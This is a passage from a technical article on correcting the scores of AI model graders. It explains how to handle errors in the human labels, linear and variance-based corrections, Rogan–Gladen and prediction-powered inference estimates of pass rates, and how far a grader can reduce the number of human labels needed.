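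The grader's scores can make an estimate of the outputs' average quality more precise than human labels alone would. Arawjo gives the effective number of labels as n/(1 − r²(1 − n/N)), where n is the number of human labels, N is the number of cases with a grade, and r is the correlation between grades and labels. With 50 labels, 1,000 grades and an r² of 0.4, the estimate is about as precise as one from 81 human labels alone. Arawjo advises leaving the grader out when r² is below about 0.2.

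### Errors in the labels

Random errors in numerical labels don't bias the mean error or the slope of y on j, because they are unrelated to the grader's score, but they inflate the spread ratio. Suppose a grader correctly reports that its true errors have a standard deviation of 0.6, and the labels have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The differences between scores and labels then have a standard deviation of 0.85, and the grader looks overconfident by a factor of 1.4.

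A second independent label on some cases makes it possible to correct for error in the labels. If two labellers are equally accurate, the variance of the difference between their labels is twice the error variance of one label. Here that variance would be 0.72, so the error variance of one label is 0.36. The variance of the difference between the grader's scores and the labels is also 0.72, and subtracting 0.36 leaves 0.36, the square of the grader's true error standard deviation of 0.6.

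Averaging several labels also helps, since the average of k independent labels has 1/k of the error variance of a single label. That probably explains why the model grader in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) agreed with averages of three labels more closely than the annotators agreed with each other.

For a fixed number of labels, labeling more cases is usually better than labeling each case twice. In the example above, the standard error of the estimated bias is 0.085 with 100 cases labeled once and 0.104 with 50 cases labeled twice. A reasonable compromise is to label most cases once and a random subset twice, which provides the estimate of label error with few extra labels.

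Random errors in pass or fail labels bias the slope. If one label in ten is flipped at random, an answer with a true probability of 0.99 gets a pass label only 89 percent of the time, and one with a true probability of 0.01 gets a pass label 11 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated grader would therefore seem far too extreme. If it stated only the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, its fitted slope b would be about 0.46.

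Consistent differences between labellers are harder to deal with, because more labels from the same people measure those differences more precisely but don't remove them. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a model that graded oral-style exams by chat and gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts. A second model, Claude Fable 5, regraded the transcripts without seeing those grades and gave the top grade to 2. The study's two authors independently regraded ten cases without seeing the machine's grades. One was more lenient than the AI regraders, and the other was about as strict as they were. The estimated bias of the original grader therefore depends on which author supplies the reference labels.

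## When one linear correction fixes both errors

Whether one linear correction can repair both a shift and a wrong spread depends on what the grader reports.

| The grader reports | Linear correction | What it repairs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score j | α + βj | Shift and compression | The distortion is linear |
| A probability p | a + b × logit(p) | A tilt towards passing or failing, and overconfidence | The distortion is linear in log-odds |
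| A score j with a standard deviation s | α + βj, which also turns s into βs | Shift and compression, but not overconfidence | The distortion is linear |

Suppose a grader halves every reference score and adds half a point, so answers that deserve 2 and 5 receive 1.5 and 3. The grader is harsh, and its scores are compressed. If j is the grader's score and y is the reference score, then j = 0.5 + 0.5y. Solving for y gives y = −1 + 2j, so a linear correction with α = −1 and β = 2 recovers every reference score. If the grader's scores also scattered around this line, the correction would not remove the scatter.

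Suppose a grader states a probability p of passing, and the correct log-odds are −0.5 + 0.5 × logit(p). The grader is overconfident and leans towards passing. The correction turns a stated 0.9 into 0.65 and a stated 0.1 into 0.17. One formula is enough because a single number expresses both the verdict and its certainty.

A judgment with an error bar consists of two numbers, a score j and a standard deviation s, and either can be wrong on its own. Adding α shifts the interval without changing its width. Multiplying the score by β also multiplies the standard deviation by |β|, so the linear correction turns (j, s) into (α + βj, |β|s). The new width is right only if |β|s equals σ, the actual standard deviation of the remaining errors.

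With 100 labels, the fit for Morandi's simulated grader gave α = 1.10, β = 0.86 and σ = 0.48. Suppose this grader also stated s = 0.2. The line would turn a score of 3 into 3.68 and the stated 0.2 into 0.17. If errors are normally distributed, a nominal 95 percent interval would then extend 0.34 points each way and cover only about 52 percent of the labels. The correct interval extends 0.94 points each way. The line would give the correct width only if s were 0.56.

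The converted width is nearly right in one common situation, where a grader's scores are a linear distortion of the reference plus scatter, and s correctly describes that scatter. Then |β|s equals σ times the absolute correlation between scores and labels, so with a correlation of 0.9 the error bar is 10 percent too narrow. But this grader wasn't overconfident about its scatter to begin with. The line only converts its error bar to the reference scale, and a wrong error bar would still be wrong after the conversion.

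### A separate equation for the width

Weather forecasters have dealt with the same problem for decades. They run several forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current weather and treat the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. The forecasts are often biased, and their spread is usually too small. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, corrected the two errors with two equations:

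mean = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₅x₅

variance = c + dS²

Here x₁ to x₅ are five forecasts of the same quantity and S² is the variance among them. Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on 48-hour forecasts for the Pacific Northwest, comparing it with the original forecasts and with a simpler method that applied a separate linear correction to each of the five forecasts. The prediction intervals were meant to cover two thirds of the outcomes.

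| Method | Pressure: coverage | Pressure: width (millibars) | Temperature: coverage | Temperature: width (kelvins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 53.9% | 3.93 | 28.7% | 2.55 |
| A line for each forecast | 40.7% | 2.77 | 31.1% | 2.44 |
| Separate mean and variance equations | 65.9% | 4.71 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

Applying a linear correction to each forecast reduced the bias but also pulled the five forecasts closer together, which narrowed the intervals. For pressure, coverage got worse. Multiplying a grader's s by a β below 1 has the same effect. The test covered only 39 days in one region, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences between the methods are large. *COBASE* (2025), a paper on a newer forecasting method, still describes the two-equation approach as widely adopted.

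For a grader, the corresponding variance equation is σ² = c + ds². An evaluator first corrects the scores, then fits c and d to the squared errors that remain. Suppose the typical remaining error is 0.4 points when the grader states s = 0.2, and 0.6 points when it states s = 0.6. Doubling every s would fix the first group but make the second group's error bars twice as wide as they should be. The equation fits both groups with c = 0.135 and d = 0.625. For a case with s = 0.4, it gives a standard deviation of about 0.48.

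The coefficient d shows whether the stated uncertainty is useful. If s has no relation to the size of the errors, d will be close to zero and every case will get about the same width, √c. This happened with most of the pressure forecasts. It would also be the correct result for a grader that claims to be nearly certain whether or not it is right.

Gneiting and colleagues also found that the fitting method affects interval width. The usual method, maximum likelihood, penalizes large misses heavily and produced intervals that were too wide, covering 72.7 percent of the temperatures instead of the intended 66.7 percent. They preferred to minimize the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts and penalizes large misses less. This may also suit graders that are usually close but occasionally far off.

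### When a straight line is the wrong shape

A linear correction assumes that the relation between scores and labels is linear, that all cases with the same score need the same correction, and that the slope is clearly above zero. Attaching a single σ to the corrected scores also assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere. The correction may stop working if the task or the grader changes.

Morandi tested how much a curve matters. The experiment treated GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 answers as the reference y and computed a simulated grader's scores as

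j = −0.5 + 0.85y + 0.4 × tanh(0.9(y − 3)) + noise

plus a bonus of 0.35 points for some verbose answers. The tanh function is S-shaped. It makes the grader's scores rise faster in the middle of the scale than near the ends. Morandi fitted a straight line and a flexible neural network, which can follow almost any smooth curve, and tested both on 200 other answers. The last column of the table measures how far the distribution of corrected scores is from that of the reference scores, with 0 for a perfect match.

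| Correction | Labels | Average shortfall | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.035 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | −0.041 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Flexible model | 100 | 0.076 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Flexible model | 1,500 | −0.039 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

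Fitting a straight line to 100 labels halved the mean absolute error, and adding another 1,400 labels didn't reduce it further. Morandi confirmed this by repeating the linear correction with 50 random draws of the noise and the test cases. The average error was 0.387 with 100 labels and 0.384 with 1,500. Once the slope and intercept are well estimated, more labels don't help because a straight line can't fit a curved relationship.

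Morandi recommends the line for 50 to 100 labels and the flexible model from about 1,000. The evidence for switching is weaker than the evidence for the plateau. With 100 labels, the flexible model's mean absolute error was already 0.016 points lower, which Morandi counts as a tie, and the line was better only at matching the distribution. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the line's error between random draws, 0.023, and Morandi ran the flexible model on only one draw.

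The experiment is also a poor test of whether a linear correction can repair compression, although Morandi describes the grader as compressing the scale. Dividing the squared correlation by β gives a slope of j on y of about 0.93, so the grader's scores rise almost as fast as the reference scores, and the correction mainly removed the shift.

A general formula shows how much the slope contributes. Adding only a constant to every score leaves an average squared error of

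σ² + (1 − β)² × variance of j

while the full line leaves σ². For Morandi's grader, this means a typical error of about 0.50 points with a constant alone and 0.48 with the line. The slope matters more when β is far from 1 and the scores are widely spread. It adds nothing when compression and scatter cancel and β equals 1.

Stated probabilities can also need a curved correction instead of a linear one. Suppose a grader's stated probabilities are correct for 90 percent of cases, but in the other 10 percent it misreads the answer and its verdict is right only half the time. If nobody can tell these cases apart, a stated probability p should be 0.9p + 0.05. Correcting a stated 0.9 to 0.86 means multiplying its log-odds by 0.83, while correcting a stated 0.999 to 0.949 means multiplying its log-odds by 0.42, so no single slope fits both.

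*Isotonic regression* is a common alternative to a line. It fits a step function and requires only that the corrected score never falls as the original score rises. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct three model graders that were stricter than a panel of medical experts, using 330 scores from the panel. Afterwards, the average difference from the panel was zero, and the graders agreed much better with each other. Isotonic regression always makes the average difference zero on the cases used for fitting, so this result isn't evidence of accuracy on new cases. Fitting all three graders to the same panel would also tend to make them agree more.

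### Unequal cases and weak slopes

A linear correction gives the same corrected score to every answer with the same original score. Suppose a grader gives 4 to both long and short answers, but the long ones deserve 3.5 and the short ones 4.5. If the two kinds are equally common, the correction will leave the score at 4. Every answer is then half a point off, even though the average error is zero. To fix this, the correction must use the answer's length as well as its score.

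Scatter can vary between kinds of cases even when one line fits them all. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* reports that a model's intervals needed an average width of 2.08 points for questions about the look of images and 3.50 points for questions about infographics. A single width would be too large for the first task and too small for the second.

An overall coverage check can miss this problem. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points in half the cases and 0.6 in the other half. The combined σ is 0.47, so a nominal 95 percent interval extends 0.93 points each way. It covers almost all labels in the first half and about 88 percent in the second. Overall coverage is about 94 percent, close to the nominal level. A variance equation can correct the widths if the grader's s is larger in the second half. If it isn't, the evaluator has to estimate σ separately for each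 kind of case.

A slope near zero causes a different failure. If β is exactly zero, the line gives every answer the average reference score, which makes the overall average correct but removes all differences between answers. If β is small but positive, estimation error can make the estimated slope negative, which reverses the ranking. With a true slope of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.14, which is typical for 30 labels, this happens in about one audit in four.

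To catch this problem, Morandi suggests that the evaluator investigate the grader's prompt, instead of correcting the scores, when there is more than a 5 percent chance that β is below 0.3. However, the 0.3 threshold works only when scores and labels have a similar spread. A perfect grader that scores from 0 to 100 has a slope of 0.04 against labels from 1 to 5. Conversely, a grader with a correlation of only 0.2 has a slope of 0.4 if its scores vary half as much as the labels. The correlation is a better measure of whether the scores are worth correcting.

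### What a linear correction leaves behind

A linear correction adds no information about individual answers because it can't change the size of the scores' correlation with the reference. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 correction methods on model graders' scores and found that 14 significantly reduced the error. But the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. A linear correction with a positive slope can't change rank correlation, but the study found the same result for methods that could have reordered the scores.

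For probabilities, a correction that keeps the order also doesn't help an evaluator choose which verdicts to trust. Afrin and Shihab show that it doesn't change the error rate for any given share of verdicts accepted. Someone who accepts the most confident 60 percent of verdicts will accept the same ones, with the same mistakes, before and after the correction. Decisions based on a fixed threshold, such as accepting every answer with a probability of at least 0.5, can change.

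The correlation r therefore limits what any line can achieve. The typical error after the best linear correction is

σ = SD(y) × √(1 − r²)

where SD(y) is the standard deviation of the reference scores. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 44 percent of that standard deviation as error, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 87 percent.

Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Brazilian essays, an addition to the original plan. Each of 200 random splits used 100 essays with human scores to fit the corrections and 400 others to test them. The table gives the typical error on the 1,000-point scale, averaged over the twelve models. It also compares the corrections for Nova Lite at the pass mark of 600 used earlier.

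| Correction | Typical error (points) | Nova Lite: wrong fails | Nova Lite: wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant added to every score | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Straight line | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the improvement came from removing the shift, which took few labels. Adding a constant estimated from 10 essays reduced the error to 167 points, and one estimated from 30 essays reduced it to 162. Sunkavalli considers the difference between the constant and the line too small to be reliable with this many labels.

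The remaining error of 154 points is about what the correlations predict. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' average correlation is 0.515, so the formula gives 154. Giving every essay the average human score would leave an error of 180 points. The original model scores had a larger error than this baseline, and the corrected scores had an error only about 14 percent smaller than the baseline's.

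The equipercentile method replaces each score with the human score at the same percentile, so the corrected scores have about the same distribution as the human ones. The correlations alone can explain its larger error, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. Even with unlimited labels, a line that matches the mean and standard deviation of the human scores leaves an error of SD(y) × √(2(1 − r)), where y is the human score and r is its correlation with the AI score. Here that is 177 points, and the observed error is 178. Restoring the full spread of the scores also magnifies their noise. The regression line is better for accurate individual scores, though it makes them less spread out than the human scores. Matching the distribution makes sense when the spread itself matters, as in a report on how many essays fall into each grade band.

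Nova Lite still misclassified 26 percent of the essays at the pass mark, whether its scores were corrected by adding a constant or by fitting a line. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models is fit to make pass or fail decisions without human help. Part of the disagreement comes from the human scores, since each essay has only one. If a second rater's scores correlated with the first's at 0.7, about the same as for the trained raters on the English essays, the best linear prediction of the first rater's scores from the second's would still have an error of about 129 points.

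### Corrections that use features of the output

A correction can improve the ranking of answers if it uses more than the grader's score. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present a model called Bridge that adds features such as length and formatting. It assumes that each answer has a *latent score*, an unobserved number on the log-odds scale, for people and another for the grader:

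grader's latent score = k × human latent score + g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

The x's are features of the answer, and each g measures how its feature shifts the grader relative to people. For pass or fail verdicts, the grader's latent score is logit(p). Subtracting the feature terms from this score and dividing by k gives the human latent score. Without features, this is the earlier linear correction on the log-odds scale, with slope b = 1/k.

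For scales with more levels, Bridge also estimates the cutoffs that divide the latent scale into grades. It needs the grader's probability for each level, which can come from token probabilities or repeated runs. Bridge converts these probabilities into one latent score per answer, then uses a regression on the human labels to estimate k, the g's and the cutoffs.

Suppose k is 1, the cutoff for a human pass is zero, and the grader undervalues length by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length. The grader gives two answers a 0.7 probability of passing, one a standard deviation longer than average and the other a standard deviation shorter. Bridge raises the longer answer's probability to 0.79 and lowers the shorter one's to 0.59, whereas any correction based on the score alone would give both answers the same probability.

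Maia Polo and colleagues tested six model graders, including GPT-4.1 and a small Llama model, on two datasets. One contained human ratings of answers on a five-level rubric, and the other contained users' choices between two chatbot answers. On both, all six graders gave long answers less credit than people did. On the chatbot comparisons, they also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text.

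A grader can prefer longer answers and still value length less than people do, so the result for length need not contradict the finding by Zarei and colleagues that graders usually chose the longer summary. The results are correlations in existing data, so length may stand in for something else, such as detail. If the people who supplied the labels overvalue length, the corrected scores will also give it too much weight.

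*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) starts from the opposite concern, that graders often reward length regardless of quality. Its method combines the score and the length in a flexible formula, ranks the answers by the result, and uses isotonic regression to convert the ranks into predicted human labels. Including length made the rankings more accurate in its experiments. Neither method requires knowing in advance whether a grader overvalues or undervalues length, because both estimate the direction from the labels.

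Adding features usually helps less than the basic correction does. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge improved on the original grades in both accuracy and calibration, averaged over the six graders. Adding features further improved the predicted probabilities on both datasets, but clearly improved accuracy only on the chatbot comparisons.

Finding out which features matter also takes many labels. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated their significance tests on smaller samples of the rubric dataset. With a tenth of the data, or roughly 280 answers, they detected 14 percent of the effects that were significant in the full dataset, and with half the data they detected 60 percent. Someone with a hundred labels is better off choosing one or two plausible features in advance than searching through dozens.

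Bridge's predictions are more robust than its estimate of k. In a simulation with a true k of 1, Maia Polo and colleagues added a curved term that the model didn't include. With a moderate curve, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.045 and the estimate of k by 0.27. With a curve twice as strong, these errors rose to 0.077 and 0.96. The corrected probabilities may still be useful, but the estimate of k no longer measures how much the grader compresses the scale.

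## Correcting a pass rate when the grader gives only pass or fail

A grader's mistakes both shift and compress a system's pass rate, even though a single pass or fail verdict can't be shifted or stretched. One linear formula describes both effects, and an evaluator who knows how often the grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails outputs can invert it to estimate the true pass rate.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

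A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly good answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of truly bad answers that it fails. If a share π of a system's answers are good, the passes consist of good answers that the grader passed correctly and bad answers that it passed by mistake:

observed pass rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

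observed pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × π

Here J is *Youden's J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. The first term is the shift, the pass rate of a system with no good answers. J is the compression, because the difference between two systems' observed pass rates is J times the difference between their true rates.

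The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is 0.6, so if the true pass rate is π, the observed rate is 0.3 + 0.6π.

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | +22 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 70% | 72% | +2 |
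| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

The grader overstates true pass rates below 75 percent and understates those above it. At 75 percent, wrong passes and wrong fails each make up 7.5 percent of all answers and cancel out. A true improvement from 60 to 70 percent looks like six points instead of ten.

### Inverting the line

Solving the equation for π gives

π = (observed pass rate − (1 − specificity)) / J

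This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For an observed pass rate of 66 percent, it gives (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6, or 60 percent.

The Rogan–Gladen formula stretches differences between pass rates by 1/J, which is 1.67 here, whereas a regression of the labels on the verdicts would shrink them. When 60 percent of a system's answers are good, 82 percent of the answers this grader passes are good, and so are 18 percent of those it fails, so the regression's slope is 0.64. Those percentages are the right predictions for individual answers from that system. For a system with 90 percent good answers, they would be 96 and 56 percent, so a regression fitted to one system would give wrong predictions for the other. The Rogan–Gladen formula works for both systems if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

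### The margin of error

In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from an audit sample, and errors in those estimates pass into the corrected rate. Suppose the grader judges N answers without labels, and the audit sample contains n₁ good and n₀ bad answers. With P for the observed pass rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[P(1 − P)/N + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J²

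The first term is the uncertainty from the test set, and the other two come from the audit sample. Dividing by J² enlarges all three.

Suppose the true rate is 60 percent, the grader judges 1,000 unlabelled answers, and a random audit adds 120 good and 80 bad ones. The 95 percent interval for the corrected rate is then ±9.9 percentage points. Leaving out the audit terms would give ±4.9 points, about half the real uncertainty. Grading more answers helps little, since even an unlimited number would leave the interval at ±8.6 points. The usual interval around the raw pass rate is only ±2.9 points, but it is centred on 66 percent and excludes the true rate.

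Lee and colleagues build their interval from this variance. To adjust for small samples, they add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, so that a grader with no mistakes in a short audit isn't treated as infallible. They simulated the example grader 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels. Their intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time at all 21 rates. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except at a few rates near the crossover.

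An evaluator can also narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to audit. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot sample of about ten of each, followed by a split close to

n₀/n₁ = (1/P − 1) × √((1 − specificity)/(1 − sensitivity))

For a system with a true pass rate of 20 percent, this rule assigns 141 of 200 labels to bad answers and 59 to good ones. With unlimited grading, the interval is 10.4 points each way, compared with 12.1 under an equal split. The rule assumes that the grader is nearly always right. A more general formula from Choi and colleagues assigns 172 labels to bad answers and 28 to good ones, which narrows the interval to 9.9 points each way.

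Bad answers can't be identified until someone labels them, so finding 100 from a system that is right 90 percent of the time takes about 1,000 labels. Labelling only the answers that the grader failed would make the grader's specificity appear to be 100 percent, because the sample would exclude every bad answer that it passed.

### When the human labels alone are better

The 200 labeled answers in the example are a random sample of the system's answers, so the plain average of their labels also estimates the pass rate. Using that average and ignoring the grader would have been better, because it is accurate to within 6.8 points, compared with 9.9 for the corrected rate.

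Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats the labels alone, assuming unlimited grading. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent even when the true pass rate is one half, the most favourable case. At 90 percent, the correction is better for true pass rates between 17 and 83 percent. They tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

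Choi and colleagues found much the same with newer models. Eight models judged each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairings of grader and system. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct labelling in only 6 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images. The comparison doesn't count the labels needed to find enough good and bad answers, so it favours the graders.

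Accuracy was a poor guide to which pairings of grader and model worked. GPT-5.5 was 89 percent accurate when judging Llama-3.1-8B, and each label used to correct its judgments was worth 1.45 labels used directly. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84 percent accurate when judging GPT-5.5, but each label used for correction was worth only 0.25 labels used directly. When most answers are correct, a grader can reach high accuracy by passing nearly everything, but its J will still be low.

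### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to learn the grader's error rates. It ignores what a random audit sample shows directly about the share of good answers. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the labels to measure the average error instead. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any kind of machine prediction, and it requires no assumptions about how the grader makes mistakes. With verdicts and labels coded as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, it has three steps:

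1. Take the grader's pass rate on the unlabelled answers. In the example this is 66 percent.
2. On the labelled answers, subtract each verdict from its label and average the results. A typical audit of 200 answers has 24 wrong passes and 12 wrong fails, so the average is −12/200, or −6 points.
3. Add the two numbers, which gives 60 percent.

The variance of the PPI estimate is P(1 − P)/N plus the variance of the differences divided by n, the number of labels. In the example, the interval is ±6.5 points, slightly narrower than the interval from the labels alone. With a worse grader, the differences vary more, and PPI can be less precise than the labels alone.

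*PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, that sets how much the estimate relies on the grader:

estimate = average label + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

The difference in brackets indicates whether the audit sample contains unusually easy or hard answers. Suppose 58 percent of the 200 labelled answers are good, and the grader passes 64 percent of them but 66 percent of the other 1,000. The audit sample was probably a little harder than average, so the estimate should rise. It stays at 58 percent with λ = 0 and rises by the full two points, to 60 percent, with λ = 1, which is ordinary PPI.

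The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = β/(1 + n/N)

where β is the slope of a regression of the labels on the verdicts, 0.64 in the example. Here λ is about 0.53, so the estimate rises to 59.1 percent. If the grader's verdicts have nothing to do with the labels, β and λ are zero, and the estimate is simply the average label.

### Subtracting a shift or inverting the line

If the labels come from the system under test, PPI and Rogan–Gladen both give the right answer on average. In the example, both lower 66 percent to 60. They differ if the labels come from another system. Suppose an evaluator measures the six-point error on the system with a true rate of 60 percent, then applies the correction to a stronger system with an observed rate of 84 percent and a true rate of 90 percent. PPI subtracts six points and gives 78 percent, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected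 84 percent. Rogan–Gladen gives 90 percent.

The grader's average error depends on the mix of good and bad answers, even when its sensitivity and specificity don't. But if sensitivity or specificity differs between two systems, using the same Rogan–Gladen correction for both can reverse the comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

With labels from the right system, the choice depends on precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that, in large samples, ordinary PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader with a positive J. PPI++ with the best λ is at least as precise as PPI, and for pass or fail verdicts no other standard method improves on it. The formulas give these results for the running example:

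| Method | Centre of the interval | 95% interval (points each way) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 66% | 2.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 60% | 9.9 |
| 200 labels alone | 60% | 6.8 |
| PPI | 60% | 6.5 |
| PPI++ | 60% | 5.6 |

The differences grow as graders get worse. In simulations by Chen and colleagues where the grader's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, which was only 0.2, whereas PPI++ reduces λ and relies more on the labels.

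J can be even lower in practice. When Mistral Large judged another model's answers to biology questions, Fiedler estimated J at 0.09, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The correction divides by J, so it isn't sensible to use when J may be zero.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. J was between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the votes as labels, the 90 percent intervals for Claude's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals rule out little.

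The PPI++ result does not justify using these graders either. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would give an interval 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula. In theory, PPI++ is never less precise than the labels alone, but *No Free Lunch*, an analysis of the method in finite samples, stresses that this guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the samples become very large. The evaluator also has to estimate λ, which adds error when there are few labels.

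### How many labels a grader can save

Arawjo's formula for the effective number of labels implies that even unlimited grading multiplies that number by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is again the correlation between grades and human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can exceed this limit if it uses random samples and only the grades and labels. In the example r² is 0.385, so the effective number for 200 labels is at most 325.

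Their main result concerns graders that are no better at grading than the tested system is at its task. If the grader agrees with the reference labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are good, r² can't exceed one half, so the grader can at most double the value of each label.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of how useful a grader is. Suppose 90 percent of a system's answers are good and the grader agrees with 90 percent of the labels. If it fails all the bad answers and an equal number of good ones, r² is 0.44, and each label gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the grader. A grader that passes everything also agrees with 90 percent of the labels, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

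The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were usually smaller than the limit. On multiple-choice questions and a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor still stayed below two when the tested system was better than the grader.

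The limit is looser when grading is easier than the task. If the grader makes a fraction ε of the mistakes that the system makes, the maximum factor is 2/ε. The graders in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, which had the right answers in front of them, were 96.5 percent accurate on exam questions. If their sensitivity and specificity were both 96.5 percent, and half the answers were good, each expert label combined with the grader's verdicts would be worth about seven labels used alone. Large savings in expert labels are therefore realistic for checking answers against a key or testing weak systems, but unlikely for open-ended work by a new model that is better than its grader, where expert labels cost the most.

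### Fourteen graders and 366 buggy programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore applied the pass-rate equation to many graders at once. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and between 86.5 and 95.4 percent of it was valid.

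Most graders had a sensitivity above 96 percent and a specificity below 25 percent, so they passed more than three quarters of the invalid feedback. For a grader at exactly those values, J is 0.21 and the crossover is at 95 percent. Its raw pass rates would look fairly accurate for these systems because nearly all the feedback was valid, but the nine-point gap between the best and worst of the six systems would appear as only two points.

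Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5 percent, and the lowest sensitivity, 83.8 percent. With a J of 0.37, it was better at telling valid from invalid feedback than a typical grader in the study. Yet the equation implies that if 93 percent of a system's feedback were valid, Gemini would pass only 81 percent of it. The largest error by any single grader was also an understatement, of 17.6 points. The grader whose raw pass rates look most accurate can therefore be one that hardly distinguishes valid from invalid feedback.

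Even with 14 graders, a simple majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points, partly because almost a tenth of the verdicts were missing or unusable. Repairing most of these verdicts cut the largest error to 4.8 points. A *minority veto*, which rejected feedback if at least four graders called it invalid, cut the largest error to 2.8 points.

Voting corrects mistakes only if the graders make different ones, and all 14 graders passed about a quarter of the invalid feedback. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a similar problem with repeated votes. A small Qwen model's accuracy on one test only rose from 46.3 percent with one vote to 48.2 percent with five.

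The veto's error is also small partly because of the systems tested. Its sensitivity was 95.5 percent and its specificity 30.9 percent, which puts the crossover at 94 percent, close to the six systems' average of 92 percent. At the same rates, a system with only 60 percent valid feedback would appear to have 85 percent.

Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the pass-rate equation to all 196 combinations of grader and system. The regression estimates 42 numbers: a true pass rate for each system, and a sensitivity and specificity for each grader. Without human labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. One can often raise or spread out all the true rates, adjust every grader's sensitivity and specificity to match, and fit the data equally well, so human labels are needed to set the scale. With labels for one system, the regression roughly matched the best vote, and with two or more it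 did better. With five, the error on the remaining system averaged 1.2 points.

The regression's 1.2 is not directly comparable with the veto's 2.8. Labelling five systems leaves only one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the 2.8 is the largest of six. The regression is probably better, since it already did better with two systems labelled and four held out, but the reported twofold improvement is likely too large.

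The regression also needs many labels, even with only five systems. The five sets the team labelled for this study contain about 5,000 pieces of feedback and took an estimated 200 hours. Labelling about 300 random pieces from a new system would take roughly 12 hours and give its pass rate with an average error of about 1.2 points, without any grader. Someone starting with no labels would therefore have to evaluate about 17 new systems before the regression saved any work. The regression makes more sense for a team that already has labels from older systems, provided that each grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new ones.

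## Whether a correction holds for new tasks, models and grader versions

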